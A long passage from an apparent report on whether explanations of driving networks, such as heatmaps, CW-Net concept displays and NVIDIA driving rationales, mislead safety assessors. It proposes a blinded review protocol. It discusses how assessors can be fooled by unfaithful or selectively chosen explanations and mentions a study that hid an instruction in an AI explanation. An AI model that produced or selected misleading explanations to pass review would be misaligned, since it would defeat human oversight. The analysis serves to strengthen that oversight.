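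Researchers tested the system in a Motional car with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov writes that the tests took place on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, but Kenny and colleagues' 2024 paper describes closed sites. The planner was an experimental version with known gaps, which the explanations were meant to help reveal.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov attributes this error to the planner's training data.

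Removing the cone showed that the car didn't need it in order to stop, which the researchers could have learned without CW-Net, but it didn't show what had caused the stop. The display gave them a possible cause. Because the planner works only through the concepts, this was a much stronger candidate than a highlighted patch on a heatmap would have been. But the display didn't show what in the scene had raised the score for a stopped vehicle. Finding that out would require more changes to the scene.

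In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner had recognised the cyclist. The display showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. After noticing this, the driver became more careful around cyclists. Later analysis showed that a backup safety system had been braking the car. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the path the planner had chosen would have led to a collision.

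The cyclist episode is the strongest example in favour of explanations in safety work. The car did the right thing each time, as it did in the clip of the woman at the kerb, and a reviewer who watched only the driving would have approved of it. The explanation rightly led an experienced professional to trust the planner less. The braking log would have exposed the same fault if anyone had thought to check which system had issued the command, but the display gave the driver a reason to be suspicious.

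These are a developer's accounts of a few memorable scenes. They don't show how often the display was wrong or unhelpful, or whether a safety driver without the display would have worked out the same things after a few more stops. In another episode, with parked cars, the researchers used a parallel variant of CW-Net, whose decisions don't depend only on the concepts. Its explanations are less faithful, so an assessor who sees "CW-Net" on a document can't tell from the name alone how strong the guarantee is.

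Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study that measured how far 120 people agreed with a mistaken belief about the car. Average agreement was 3.37 among people who had CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the control group. MIT News reports that explanations also significantly improved non-experts' predictions of the car's behaviour in real scenes recorded in Las Vegas.

The explanation had a large effect, about two points, and moved people in the right direction. But the participants had to trust it because they couldn't check what the planner had done, so an incorrect explanation from the same display might have moved them just as far the other way.

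### When the concept itself is wrong

According to the 2024 paper, CW-Net identified concepts with 54% accuracy and 23% precision. At that precision, about 77 of every 100 times the display shows a concept such as "close to cyclist", it will be a false alarm.

Low precision is common when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose 2 of every 100 scenes have a cyclist nearby, and the classifier catches both but also reports a cyclist in 6 of the other 98. It is right about 94 of the 100 scenes, but only 2 of its 8 reports of a cyclist are correct, a precision of 25%. Low precision therefore doesn't mean the classifier is guessing, but most of the reports a person in the car sees would still be wrong.

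MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million scenes with labelled concepts, and that this lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The article gives no accuracy figure. An assessor would need accuracy figures for each concept, measured on the version in the car, since errors about cyclists matter more than errors about traffic cones.

CW-Net's explanations can be faithful in Tomov's sense even when the concepts are false. If the score for a stopped vehicle is high and the car brakes because of it, the display has correctly reported the cause, even if the road is empty. That is how the cone episode helped the researchers. But the guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step from the scores, *c*, to the path, not the earlier steps in which the network works out the scores from the sensor data.

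The network could still be responding to the yellow bollard. If it was trained on the footage with the yellow posts, it could learn to raise its score for "approaching pedestrian" whenever it detects a post. When the woman steps off the kerb beside the bollard, the display would show "approaching pedestrian" and the car would brake because of that score, but the bollard would have raised it. An assessor would see a car that stopped for a pedestrian, with a built-in explanation to match, and would have even less reason to ask for the edited clip than with an ordinary heatmap.

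The error in the cone episode was easier to notice because the display reported a stopped vehicle when there was none. If a broken-down van had been standing there, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the concept, whatever had raised its score. So even with CW-Net, the driver catches errors that contradict what they can see on the road, but finding other errors takes a test such as removing the cone.

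The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the decisions of an existing planner. If a manufacturer used CW-Net to produce explanations but put the original planner in its cars, the explanations would be faithful to CW-Net but not necessarily to the planner driving the cars. Even if the two performed similarly on average, they could make different decisions in a particular scene, or make the same decision for different reasons.

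### Safety drivers and test engineers

CW-Net seems to be the only driving explanation method studied with safety drivers or test engineers. Kenny and colleagues interviewed four safety drivers and one engineer, but the 2024 paper doesn't report their answers. The other participants across these studies were passengers, students, licensed drivers and online volunteers, and no experiment asked them to approve a vehicle.

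Safety drivers can watch the concept display during ordinary test runs, an advantage that assessors usually lack. In the cyclist episode, nobody had selected the moments at which the driver saw that the concept was missing. A file of chosen clips might include the same stop but show no sign of the problem. An assessor observing the car in real traffic could ask to have the concept display running, along with a log of which system applied the brakes.

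## Why might an assessor be misled, and how much should an explanation count?

The experiments show how explanations change people's judgements of an AI system, but few tested why. Psychologists have several accounts, some of which long predate heatmaps of neural networks. The participants in the psychologists' studies were mainly students and online volunteers, and none was approving a vehicle, so applying these accounts to assessors is an inference.

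### Treating a claim as true

When people explain why something might be true, they tend to become more confident that it is. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants who had to explain a link between two things, such as why people who take risks make better firefighters, believed in it more strongly than a control group did. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews experiments of this kind and proposes that people explain a claim by assuming for the moment that it is true and checking how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem and what they look for next, at the expense of other possibilities. Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

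An assessor who checks whether a heatmap supports the claim "the network brakes for pedestrians" is doing a similar task. With that claim in mind, the assessor sees that the bright patch on the woman at the kerb fits it and doesn't consider the bollard.

The people in Koehler's review produced the explanations themselves, though, whereas an assessor gets them from someone else. Tešić and Hahn (2023) tested explanations supplied by someone else in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*. They had 130 people read five claims about history, health and policy, such as that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. About half also read a few sentences explaining each claim (for the Black Death, that healthy people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country). Average confidence was 58.9% without the explanations and 70.0% with them.

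In a later experiment with 959 people, the claims came from a character in a dialogue, who was either an expert or a layperson.

| Who made the claim | Confidence in the claim alone | Confidence in the claim with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% |

A layperson who gave an explanation was almost as convincing as an expert who gave none. Explaining also made the speaker seem more reliable, raising the average rating from 45 to 58 out of 100 in an earlier experiment with 52 people. A clear explanation may therefore improve an assessor's opinion of the engineer who presents it. That opinion could carry over to other claims in the file, though Tešić and Hahn did not test this.

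These results don't amount to overtrust. The explainers were human, and other people had already rated their explanations as good. Someone who can explain how a thing works often knows more about it, so some extra confidence is reasonable. How much depends on how easily a person could explain a false claim equally well.

### The feeling of understanding

People also overrate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to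 write the accounts. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later studies have reported the illusion in experts too.

Researchers have tested this psychological account more directly on AI explanations than the others. Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of a model's decisions and then had them apply what they had learned. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), this consistently lowered people's sense of understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that they predicted the model's decisions poorly in new cases. Baer and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since their participants' sense of understanding fell more slowly than their performance as the heatmaps got worse.

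An explanation can also seem clear because of what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found machine-learning explanations easy to understand when they grasped what was stated, even if they understood little of what was not. A reviewer could likewise find a simple gradient heatmap clear without noticing that it doesn't show the direction of the effect.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also become falsely confident when they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Assessors know very well what a car should do at a crossing, and may mistake this for knowing how the network does it. This is also an inference, and assessors who have spent years looking for faults in braking systems may be more careful about the difference than most people.

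### Technical detail and pictures

In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying. Participants read about psychological findings, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. With each finding they read either a good explanation, which gave a reason for it, or a bad one, which only restated it. Some explanations of both kinds also mentioned brain scans and frontal-lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the explanation.

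The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 neuroscience experts, who were less satisfied with good explanations that included it. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, similarly found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Their online study had 430 participants, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among lay people.

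Expertise protected people from being swayed by the irrelevant detail, but it did not detectably improve their ability to tell real explanations from empty ones. In the online study, the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations was small at every level of expertise, and even some experts rated a mere restatement 2 or 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. The expertise that helped was in neuroscience, the field that made the explanations sound impressive. For heatmaps and concept scores, the equivalent would be expertise in machine learning, which the European rules do not name among the subjects an assessor must know.

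A heatmap looks a little like a brain scan, and studies of brain images suggest that such a picture may do little by itself to persuade people. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image made the accompanying text more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on that result and failed. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined the data with the original study's, and concluded that a brain image had little to no influence. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little support for the idea that brain images persuade, and noted that the study by Weisberg and colleagues, sometimes cited in its favour, did not test images.

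So there is little reason to worry about coloured overlays simply because they are pictures. This agrees with the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, in which written explanations misled people more than heatmaps did. *Explainability Pitfalls* describes the closest AI parallel to the neuroscience effect: people with an AI background tended to trust bare Q-values they did not fully understand. That study is not a direct test, because it looked at how people read numbers and did not add irrelevant detail to an explanation.

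### How much is a plausible heatmap worth?

Regardless of what might mislead assessors, they need to know how much confidence a plausible heatmap justifies. That depends on how often sound networks produce plausible heatmaps and how often defective networks do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that, before seeing any heatmap, an assessor thinks there is a 0.80 chance that a network is sound. Plausible heatmaps appear for 90% of sound networks and 70% of defective ones. Among 1,000 networks like this one, the numbers would be:

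| | Sound | Defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible heatmap | 720 | 140 | 860 |
| Odd heatmap | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| All networks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 networks with plausible heatmaps, 720 are sound, so the chance that this network is sound rises from 0.80 to 0.84. The same calculation works with odds. The odds of soundness start at 4 to 1, and the assessor multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence appears when the network is sound:

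4 × (0.90 / 0.70) = 4 × 1.29 = 5.14

Odds of 5.14 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.84.

Now suppose a reviewer assumes that only 20% of defective networks would produce such a good-looking heatmap. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5, and the probability that the network is sound is 0.95. The reviewer has read the heatmap and done the arithmetic correctly, but thinks the remaining chance of a defect is 5% when it is really 16%.

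Even if driving tests had already raised the starting probability from 0.80 to 0.99, a plausible heatmap should cut the odds of a defect by only about a fifth, whereas this reviewer would cut them by more than three-quarters.

Koehler's mechanism would lead to this kind of mistake. A reviewer who assumes the network is sound and asks whether the heatmap fits is thinking about the 90%. The 70% matters just as much, but to estimate it the reviewer has to imagine a defective network and what its heatmap would look like. Combining the two ideas this way is an inference, and no experiment seems to have asked assessors to estimate either number.

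Nobody knows how often a defective driving network produces explanations that assessors find convincing. There is some reason to think the rate isn't small, since Chu and colleagues' participants rated a flawed network's heatmaps almost as highly as genuine ones. Experiments with planted defects could measure it.

In this example, an odd heatmap is more informative than a plausible one. Of the 140 networks with odd heatmaps, 60 are defective, so the chance that such a network is sound falls from 0.80 to 0.57, whereas a plausible heatmap raises it only to 0.84. An odd heatmap is a good reason to test further, although most networks with odd heatmaps are still sound.

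### When the developer picks the examples

A file usually contains several heatmaps, and several plausible ones are stronger evidence than one if the clips are independent of one another. Suppose the percentages now apply to individual clips, so that a sound network produces a plausible heatmap for 90% of clips and a defective network does so for 70%. If the assessor draws ten independent clips at random, all ten heatmaps will look plausible for 35% of sound networks and only 3% of defective ones. When all ten do look plausible, the chance that the network is sound rises to 0.98.

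Now suppose the developer makes heatmaps for 100 clips and puts the ten best in the file. A sound network would produce about 90 plausible heatmaps and a defective one about 70, so either could easily supply ten. The selected heatmaps look as good as the random ones, but the likelihood ratio is practically 1, so the probability that the network is sound stays at 0.80.

The same thing happens if the developer tries several explanation methods and shows the most convincing result. If three methods each have a 70% chance of making a defective network look good, and their results are independent, at least one will succeed 97% of the time. For a sound network the figure is 99.9%, so the most convincing result is almost no evidence that the network is sound. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when an engineer thinks the first two methods are noisy and picks the third because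 its patch is in the right place.

Even randomly selected clips may share a flaw. In the city with the painted kerbs, a heatmap coarse enough to cover both the bar and the pedestrian would look plausible in clip after clip, so ten such clips would give an assessor little more evidence than one.

An explanation is stronger evidence if defective networks would rarely produce it. Suppose the engineer removes the bollard from a clip and the car still stops for the woman. If 95% of sound networks would pass this test and only 5% of networks that brake for bollards would, then passing it has a likelihood ratio of 19 and would raise the probability that the network is sound from 0.80 to 0.99. But this applies only to the bollard defect, because a network that brakes for some other spurious cue would pass as easily as a sound one.

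### A measured ratio for one driving network

One study provides real data for calculating a likelihood ratio. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving network made by their employer, NVIDIA. The network uses video from several cameras to plan the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short rationale, such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead."

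The researchers ran the network on 1,996 recorded scenes, then again with eight kinds of disturbance to the video, including noise, fog, darkness and glare. They counted a rationale as changed if even one word differed. The rationale changed in 64.7% of cases where the planned path moved by more than a set threshold, and in 10.2% of cases where it moved less.

The rationale therefore stayed unchanged in 35.3% of the runs with large path changes and 89.8% of the rest. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of a stable path, compared with 1.29 in the invented example. An unchanged rationale still leaves a lot of doubt, because about 23% of the disturbed runs with one had a large path change, compared with about 44% of all disturbed runs.

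A changed rationale is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favour of a large path change. As with odd heatmaps, the useful information comes mostly from explanations that look wrong. But an assessor needs two runs of the same scene to see a change. The confidence of a single rationale doesn't help, because the network's rationales were equally confident whether the video was clean or corrupted. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also point out that the path and the rationale may respond to the same internal information without one causing the other, so a stable rationale doesn't prove that the network acted for the stated reason.

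The second paper, *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), reports a less favourable figure. The four researchers, all at NVIDIA, applied seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths to 1,996 clips from the company's driving data. In the quarter of disturbed runs where the planned path changed most (19,461 runs), at least one of the rationale's three fields (action, target and reason) changed only 48.4% of the time. In the other 10,000 or so runs, all three stayed the same. The figure is probably lower than in the first paper because a change of wording counted only if it altered one of these fields, and the disturbances were also different.

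The researchers altered the brightness of one clip in which the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed. The path deviated by 32 m, but the rationale did not change. When they used SHAP to rank the features that might account for the deviation, the brightness change, which was the true cause, came eighth. Four of the top five features described the shape of the path, so the top of the list mostly described the deviation rather than its cause.

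The 32 m figure probably means that the path in this clip moved by about 4 m at a typical point, which is still enough to take a car past a stop line. *Lost in Fog* defines path deviation as the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all 64 points of the planned path, so a path that shifts by 4 m at every point scores 32 m. The second paper seems likely to use the same measure. On this reading, the 5 m threshold for a large path change in the first paper corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 m. Other results in the first paper support this reading, because the network's average distance from the recorded path was 2.0 m on clean video and no more than 2.3 m on disturbed video.

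The example also isn't typical, because the researchers chose it from cases in which the rationale had not changed. SHAP was explaining a separate statistical model built to predict the size of the deviation, not the driving network itself, and on new data that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation. The low rank of the true cause may therefore reflect a poor model as much as a weakness of SHAP. For an assessor, the 48.4% result matters more, since it doesn't depend on a chosen example.

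### A ranked list is not a chain of causes

Priyadershi and colleagues argue that the ranked list would have been the wrong kind of evidence even if it had put brightness first. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, describes a chain of events in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness in an AI component, the component makes an error, and the error spreads through the system until the car does something dangerous. Manufacturers have to analyse the weaknesses and errors in this chain. A ranked list could show that brightness was important, but not what it led to or where the chain might have been broken.

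In their view, better engineering can't fix this, because SHAP measures how features are associated with an output, whereas a cause-and-effect chain is a claim about what would happen if someone changed one of the conditions. They drew up 19 requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 and three other safety documents, then scored six kinds of explanation on whether each kind's form could meet them. GradCAM, a common type of heatmap, failed 14 of the 19. For identifying hazards, a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, scored 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method scored 3. Causal models also clearly led in managing training data and investigating incidents, but not in the other four stages of development and use.

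These scores are less objective than they look. The researchers assigned them themselves and interpreted "causal" in the standards strictly, as requiring evidence about interventions. They acknowledge that other readings would favour no particular method. The scores also measure only the form of an explanation, so a causal model with every arrow in the wrong place would still get full marks.

Using their causal model at its strictest statistical setting, the researchers found an effect for only three of the seven kinds of disturbance, although a simple comparison of clean and disturbed runs found an effect for all seven. When they tried to identify the cause from the network's behaviour alone, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause.

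They therefore accept that methods such as SHAP are still useful for screening. SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the silent failures they examined, where the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the rationale stayed the same. An engineer could use such a list to decide what to test next, as long as nobody presents it as the main evidence of cause. This use is sensible and fits the arithmetic above. Following up a suspicious explanation that turns out to be wrong leads only to an unnecessary test, but a reassuring explanation that is often wrong is more dangerous because it may lead someone to skip a test that was needed.

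### What might make it worse or better in a real approval

The closest evidence from certification itself comes from interviews that Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) report in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. They interviewed 15 people who knew about both AI certification and explanation methods. The researchers found them through their own contacts, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Several had used explanations successfully to find errors during development. Some thought explanations would make little difference to certification. Others thought explanations should be part of it, but mostly saw them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing.

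Two interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of the standards but have no process for checking whether it is correct, which makes overtrust more likely. Certifiers can usually assume that the evidence for conventional products is correct, but an explanation method can produce false evidence even if everyone is honest. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible when this happens. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that their explanations are correct, and certifiers would need deep knowledge of AI to examine how they were produced.

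A third interviewee pointed out that testing normally relies on a "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that a result for one input also holds for similar inputs. With a learned network, it is hard to say which inputs count as similar, so a result for one clip of a woman at the kerb may not hold for all pedestrians. A heatmap can appear to justify generalising from that clip by suggesting that the network responds to pedestrians in general.

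The standards could add to the pressure. ISO 21448 recommends analysing how interpretable a network is, to show that its decisions are based on relevant data. According to Fresz and colleagues, this analysis can serve as a pass/fail criterion. A manufacturer would then have reason to look for a heatmap that passes, and an assessor might feel entitled to check no further. This is an inference, since the interviews didn't cover any approval in which it happened.

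The interviewees said that practitioners often choose an explanation method because it is easy to use, and that different methods can give different explanations of the same decision. If the developer chose the method, ran it and selected the results, an assessor who depends on the developer's tools can't tell how many less convincing heatmaps were left out.

Time pressure probably makes overtrust worse. The interviewees named experts' lack of time as one reason explanation projects fail. It also takes longer to consider what a defective network's heatmap would look like than to check whether the heatmap at hand looks right. But the hiring experiments suggested that more time alone may not fix the problem.

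Commercial dependence could have a similar effect. A testing body that wants a manufacturer's repeat business has a reason to accept a clear explanation instead of asking for another month of tests. No experiment on explanations seems to have varied who pays the reviewer, so this is also an inference.

A safety case may encourage people to look for supporting evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Critics of safety cases often mention the British Nimrod patrol aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that people involved in its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

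Defenders of safety cases reply that any assessment method is open to confirmation bias, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to attack. Some have also changed the method so that engineers must list reasons an argument might fail and answer each one. This reply is convincing only if someone does attack the argument. Koehler's review gives Leveson's objection some support from psychology, since building a safety case means treating "this system is safe" as true for months. An engineer in that position might accept a heatmap that highlights a pedestrian as evidence of safety, and dismiss one that highlights a tree as a fault in the heatmap method.

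Requiring assessors to record their reasons could help or harm, depending on what the form asks for. Koehler's account suggests that an assessor who writes down why the network is safe will become more confident that it is. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less confident when asked to write out how something works. Fernbach and colleagues found the same contrast with political policies, according to the abstract that Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. People who had to explain in detail how a policy works realised they understood it less well than they had thought, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for their preferences did not have these effects.

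Those participants were not assessors, and a policy isn't a neural network, but both kinds of form would be easy to try. The first could ask why the assessor accepts the claim that the network brakes for pedestrians, and the assessor could answer by citing the heatmap. The second could ask for each step between the camera image and the braking command, along with the test that supports it. For the clip of the woman at the kerb, the assessor would have to leave most of the second form blank.

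## Does it help to withhold information from the reviewer?

The order in which assessors receive evidence may matter as much as the form they fill in. An assessor who has already seen a heatmap highlighting the woman at the kerb will find it harder to think of the bollard beside her. Organisers of a blinded review can withhold four things, each to prevent a different mistake.

| What the assessor does not see yet | The mistake this guards against |
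|---|---|
| The explanation | Judging the driving with the explanation already in mind |
| The developer's reading of it, such as "the network attended to the pedestrian" | Looking only for details that fit the claim |
| Whether it came from a sound network, a defective one or a scrambled sham | Feeling reassured because there is an explanation at all |
| What the car did next | Taking a correct stop as proof of a good reason |

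Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used "blinded" in a different sense, for participants who had no warning about the spurious cue. Researchers have mainly tested delaying an AI's advice, and their participants were online workers, trainee teachers and veterinary radiologists.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In a two-step workflow, people commit to an answer, then see the AI's and may revise their own. This is one form of cognitive forcing, meaning any technique that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think.

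Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestions in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to swap for one with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested swaps and gave reasons for them. Some participants saw its suggestions at once, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

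When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion and explanation right away chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing device, such as having to decide first or wait 30 seconds. The devices raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right, so the devices recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three devices worked about equally well, so this result gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second wait.

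Across all questions, the two groups with AI scored almost the same, 56% and 57%. The people with forcing devices must therefore have done about five points worse when the AI was right. An assessor can accept that trade, since needless doubt leads only to some extra tests.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also found the forcing designs more complex. If an authority lets its assessors choose the review format they find most comfortable, it could easily end up with the one that misleads them most.

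In a larger study, deciding first improved scores by only about 1%. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 online workers estimate whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 estimate whether borrowers would default. People who made their own estimate before seeing the model's estimate scored 0.782 in the court task and 0.813 in the loan task, where 1 is a perfect score. People who saw the model's estimate from the start scored 0.774 and 0.802. The differences were statistically significant, but the model alone scored higher than either group.

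Green and Chen also asked people how accurate they thought the model was, which is closer to an assessor's job. No group could judge this accurately, and among the people who decided first, those whose cases the model had handled better tended to rate it as less accurate. Deciding first helped people a little with the cases but didn't help them judge the model.

The best evidence on professionals comes from a small study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts along with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after making a diagnosis. When the AI reported a finding, those who saw its verdicts immediately agreed 71% of the time, and those who diagnosed first agreed 65% of the time. On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, those who diagnosed first were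 slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

The radiologists took no longer when they decided first, but they found the AI less useful and revised only about 5% of the diagnoses it disagreed with. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because the radiologists already looked harder when the stakes were high. Assessors might also look harder in high-stakes cases.

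The clearest benefit comes from a recent test of written advice, which resembles a driving rationale more than a risk score does. In Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and the reason for it in 12 classroom cases. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error in professional-sounding prose. When the advice was misleading, the 72 trainees who decided before reading it got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the 76 who read it first. Trainees who had no advice scored about the same as those who decided first. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss from deciding first.

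### When the explanation agrees with the first verdict

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer faces a conflict if the AI disagrees. If the AI agrees, the reviewer has little reason to look further, even when both are wrong.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 online participants who predicted which university students would drop out. All of them made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so the study can't show whether deciding first helped. Participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer. In one case the researchers hid an instruction in the AI's explanation, and 87% of participants, all of whom the AI had agreed with, missed it.

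When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, participants gave up that answer 34% of the time. Those without AI experience who read explanations as text did so 73% of the time. They switched only slightly more often, 77% of the time, when the AI was right and they were wrong, so the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. These breakdowns are exploratory, but they suggest that recording a first answer gives people little protection against a fluent explanation.

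Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, went further and showed people the AI's answer only when they had disagreed with it. The 86 online participants judged whether two photos showed the same man, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different from when they saw the advice from the start. When the AI was wrong, they did worse. In about a quarter of those cases they had made the same mistake as the AI, so they got no warning. In another of the experiments, people could choose whether to see the advice. They followed it more when they had asked for it, but again with no overall gain, so making heatmaps optional is unlikely to solve the problem.

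An assessor reviewing the clip of the woman at the kerb is in the same position, because the heatmap matches the first verdict that the car stopped for her.

### What forensic scientists and physicists hold back

Forensic scientists have a remedy that goes further than recording a verdict first. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Investigators later blamed the error partly on circular reasoning, in which an examiner who has seen the suspect's print starts to find its features in the blurred print from the scene.

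To prevent bias, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) proposed linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner studies the evidence before seeing the suspect's material. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the questioned document before seeing any of the suspect's writing. Dror explains in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that the order matters even for information the examiner needs, because relevant information can bias too. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that ranks information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

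In a driving review, the raw clip and the vehicle's logs correspond to the print from the crime scene, and the heatmap to the suspect's print. The assessor would first list everything in the clip that might have made the car brake. In the case of the woman at the kerb, the list would include her, the wet road, any parked cars and the yellow bollard. The assessor would then see the heatmap, and finally the developer's reading. The list matters more than a verdict recorded in advance, because the assessor writes down the bollard before a bright patch on the heatmap draws attention to the woman.

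Researchers have measured the bias that sequential unmasking is meant to prevent. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a small early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These experiments are strong evidence that context sways experts, but they don't test whether laboratories that adopt sequential unmasking make fewer errors.

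Physicists use blind analysis to guard against a different weakness, the freedom to keep adjusting an analysis until the answer looks right. Software adds a secret offset to the result, and someone removes it only after the team has settled every choice about the data. In a 2015 comment in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt the practice. They based their argument on experience in physics and did not test it in a trial.

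An engineer who tests the bollard has the same freedom. Suppose the engineer runs 50 clips with the bollard edited out and 50 with the woman edited out, and in some clips the editing leaves smears on the road. An engineer who knows which runs are which may be tempted to discard a run as a bad edit because the car failed to stop for the woman. A colleague could label the two batches A and B and show the engineer the edited images without the car's response. The engineer would discard the bad edits and set the pass mark before seeing the results.

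### Sham explanations and hidden outcomes

A sham explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. It looks like an explanation but carries no information about the network, so any confidence it produces must come from something other than its content. Dinu and colleagues' Airbnb experiment used charts of random scores as the sham, which made it possible to attribute about seven percentage points to the content of the real SHAP charts.

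A sham explanation has to look convincing for the comparison to be fair. Chu and colleagues' participants rated random heatmaps below genuine ones, so a reviewer might notice that a random heatmap is a sham. An edge-detection filter would make a better sham heatmap, since its output can look much like a real one. A language model could write a sham rationale by describing the video without any access to the driving network. If the developer's own rationales come from a second model that sees only the video and the car's motion, they would be nearly the same kind of thing as the sham, and an assessor ought to know this.

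Hiding the outcome addresses the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. In a 1988 study by Baron and Hershey, students rated the same medical decision as better when the patient did well. Nobody seems to have tested this with driving networks, but the reasoning easily applies to them, because an assessor who sees the car in the clip stop correctly could judge its decision by that result. Assessors have to see what a car does before they approve it, so the outcome can stay hidden only until they have predicted it.

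### A protocol for a driving review

The protocol below combines these practices, but nobody has tested it as a whole on assessors. It needs a coordinator at the testing body who prepares the material and does not judge the network.

1. The assessor reads the claim, "the network brakes for pedestrians", and the operational design domain, then writes down which behaviours would count against the claim. Stopping at an empty crossing would be one, and driving on when someone steps out between parked vans would be another.
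2. The coordinator draws scenes at random from a pool that the manufacturer did not select, and cuts each clip just before the car responds. The assessor lists everything that might make the car brake and predicts what it will do.
3. The coordinator plays the rest of each clip. The assessor records a first verdict: the probability that the claim holds, and the tests still needed.
4. The coordinator shows two sets of explanations, one real and one sham, in random order and without labels. After each set, the assessor updates the probability and the list of tests, and predicts the car's action in fresh scenes.
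5. The coordinator hands over the developer's reading of the real explanations, and the assessor records any change.
6. The coordinator reveals which set was the sham. The assessor writes the final verdict and gives a reason for every change along the way.

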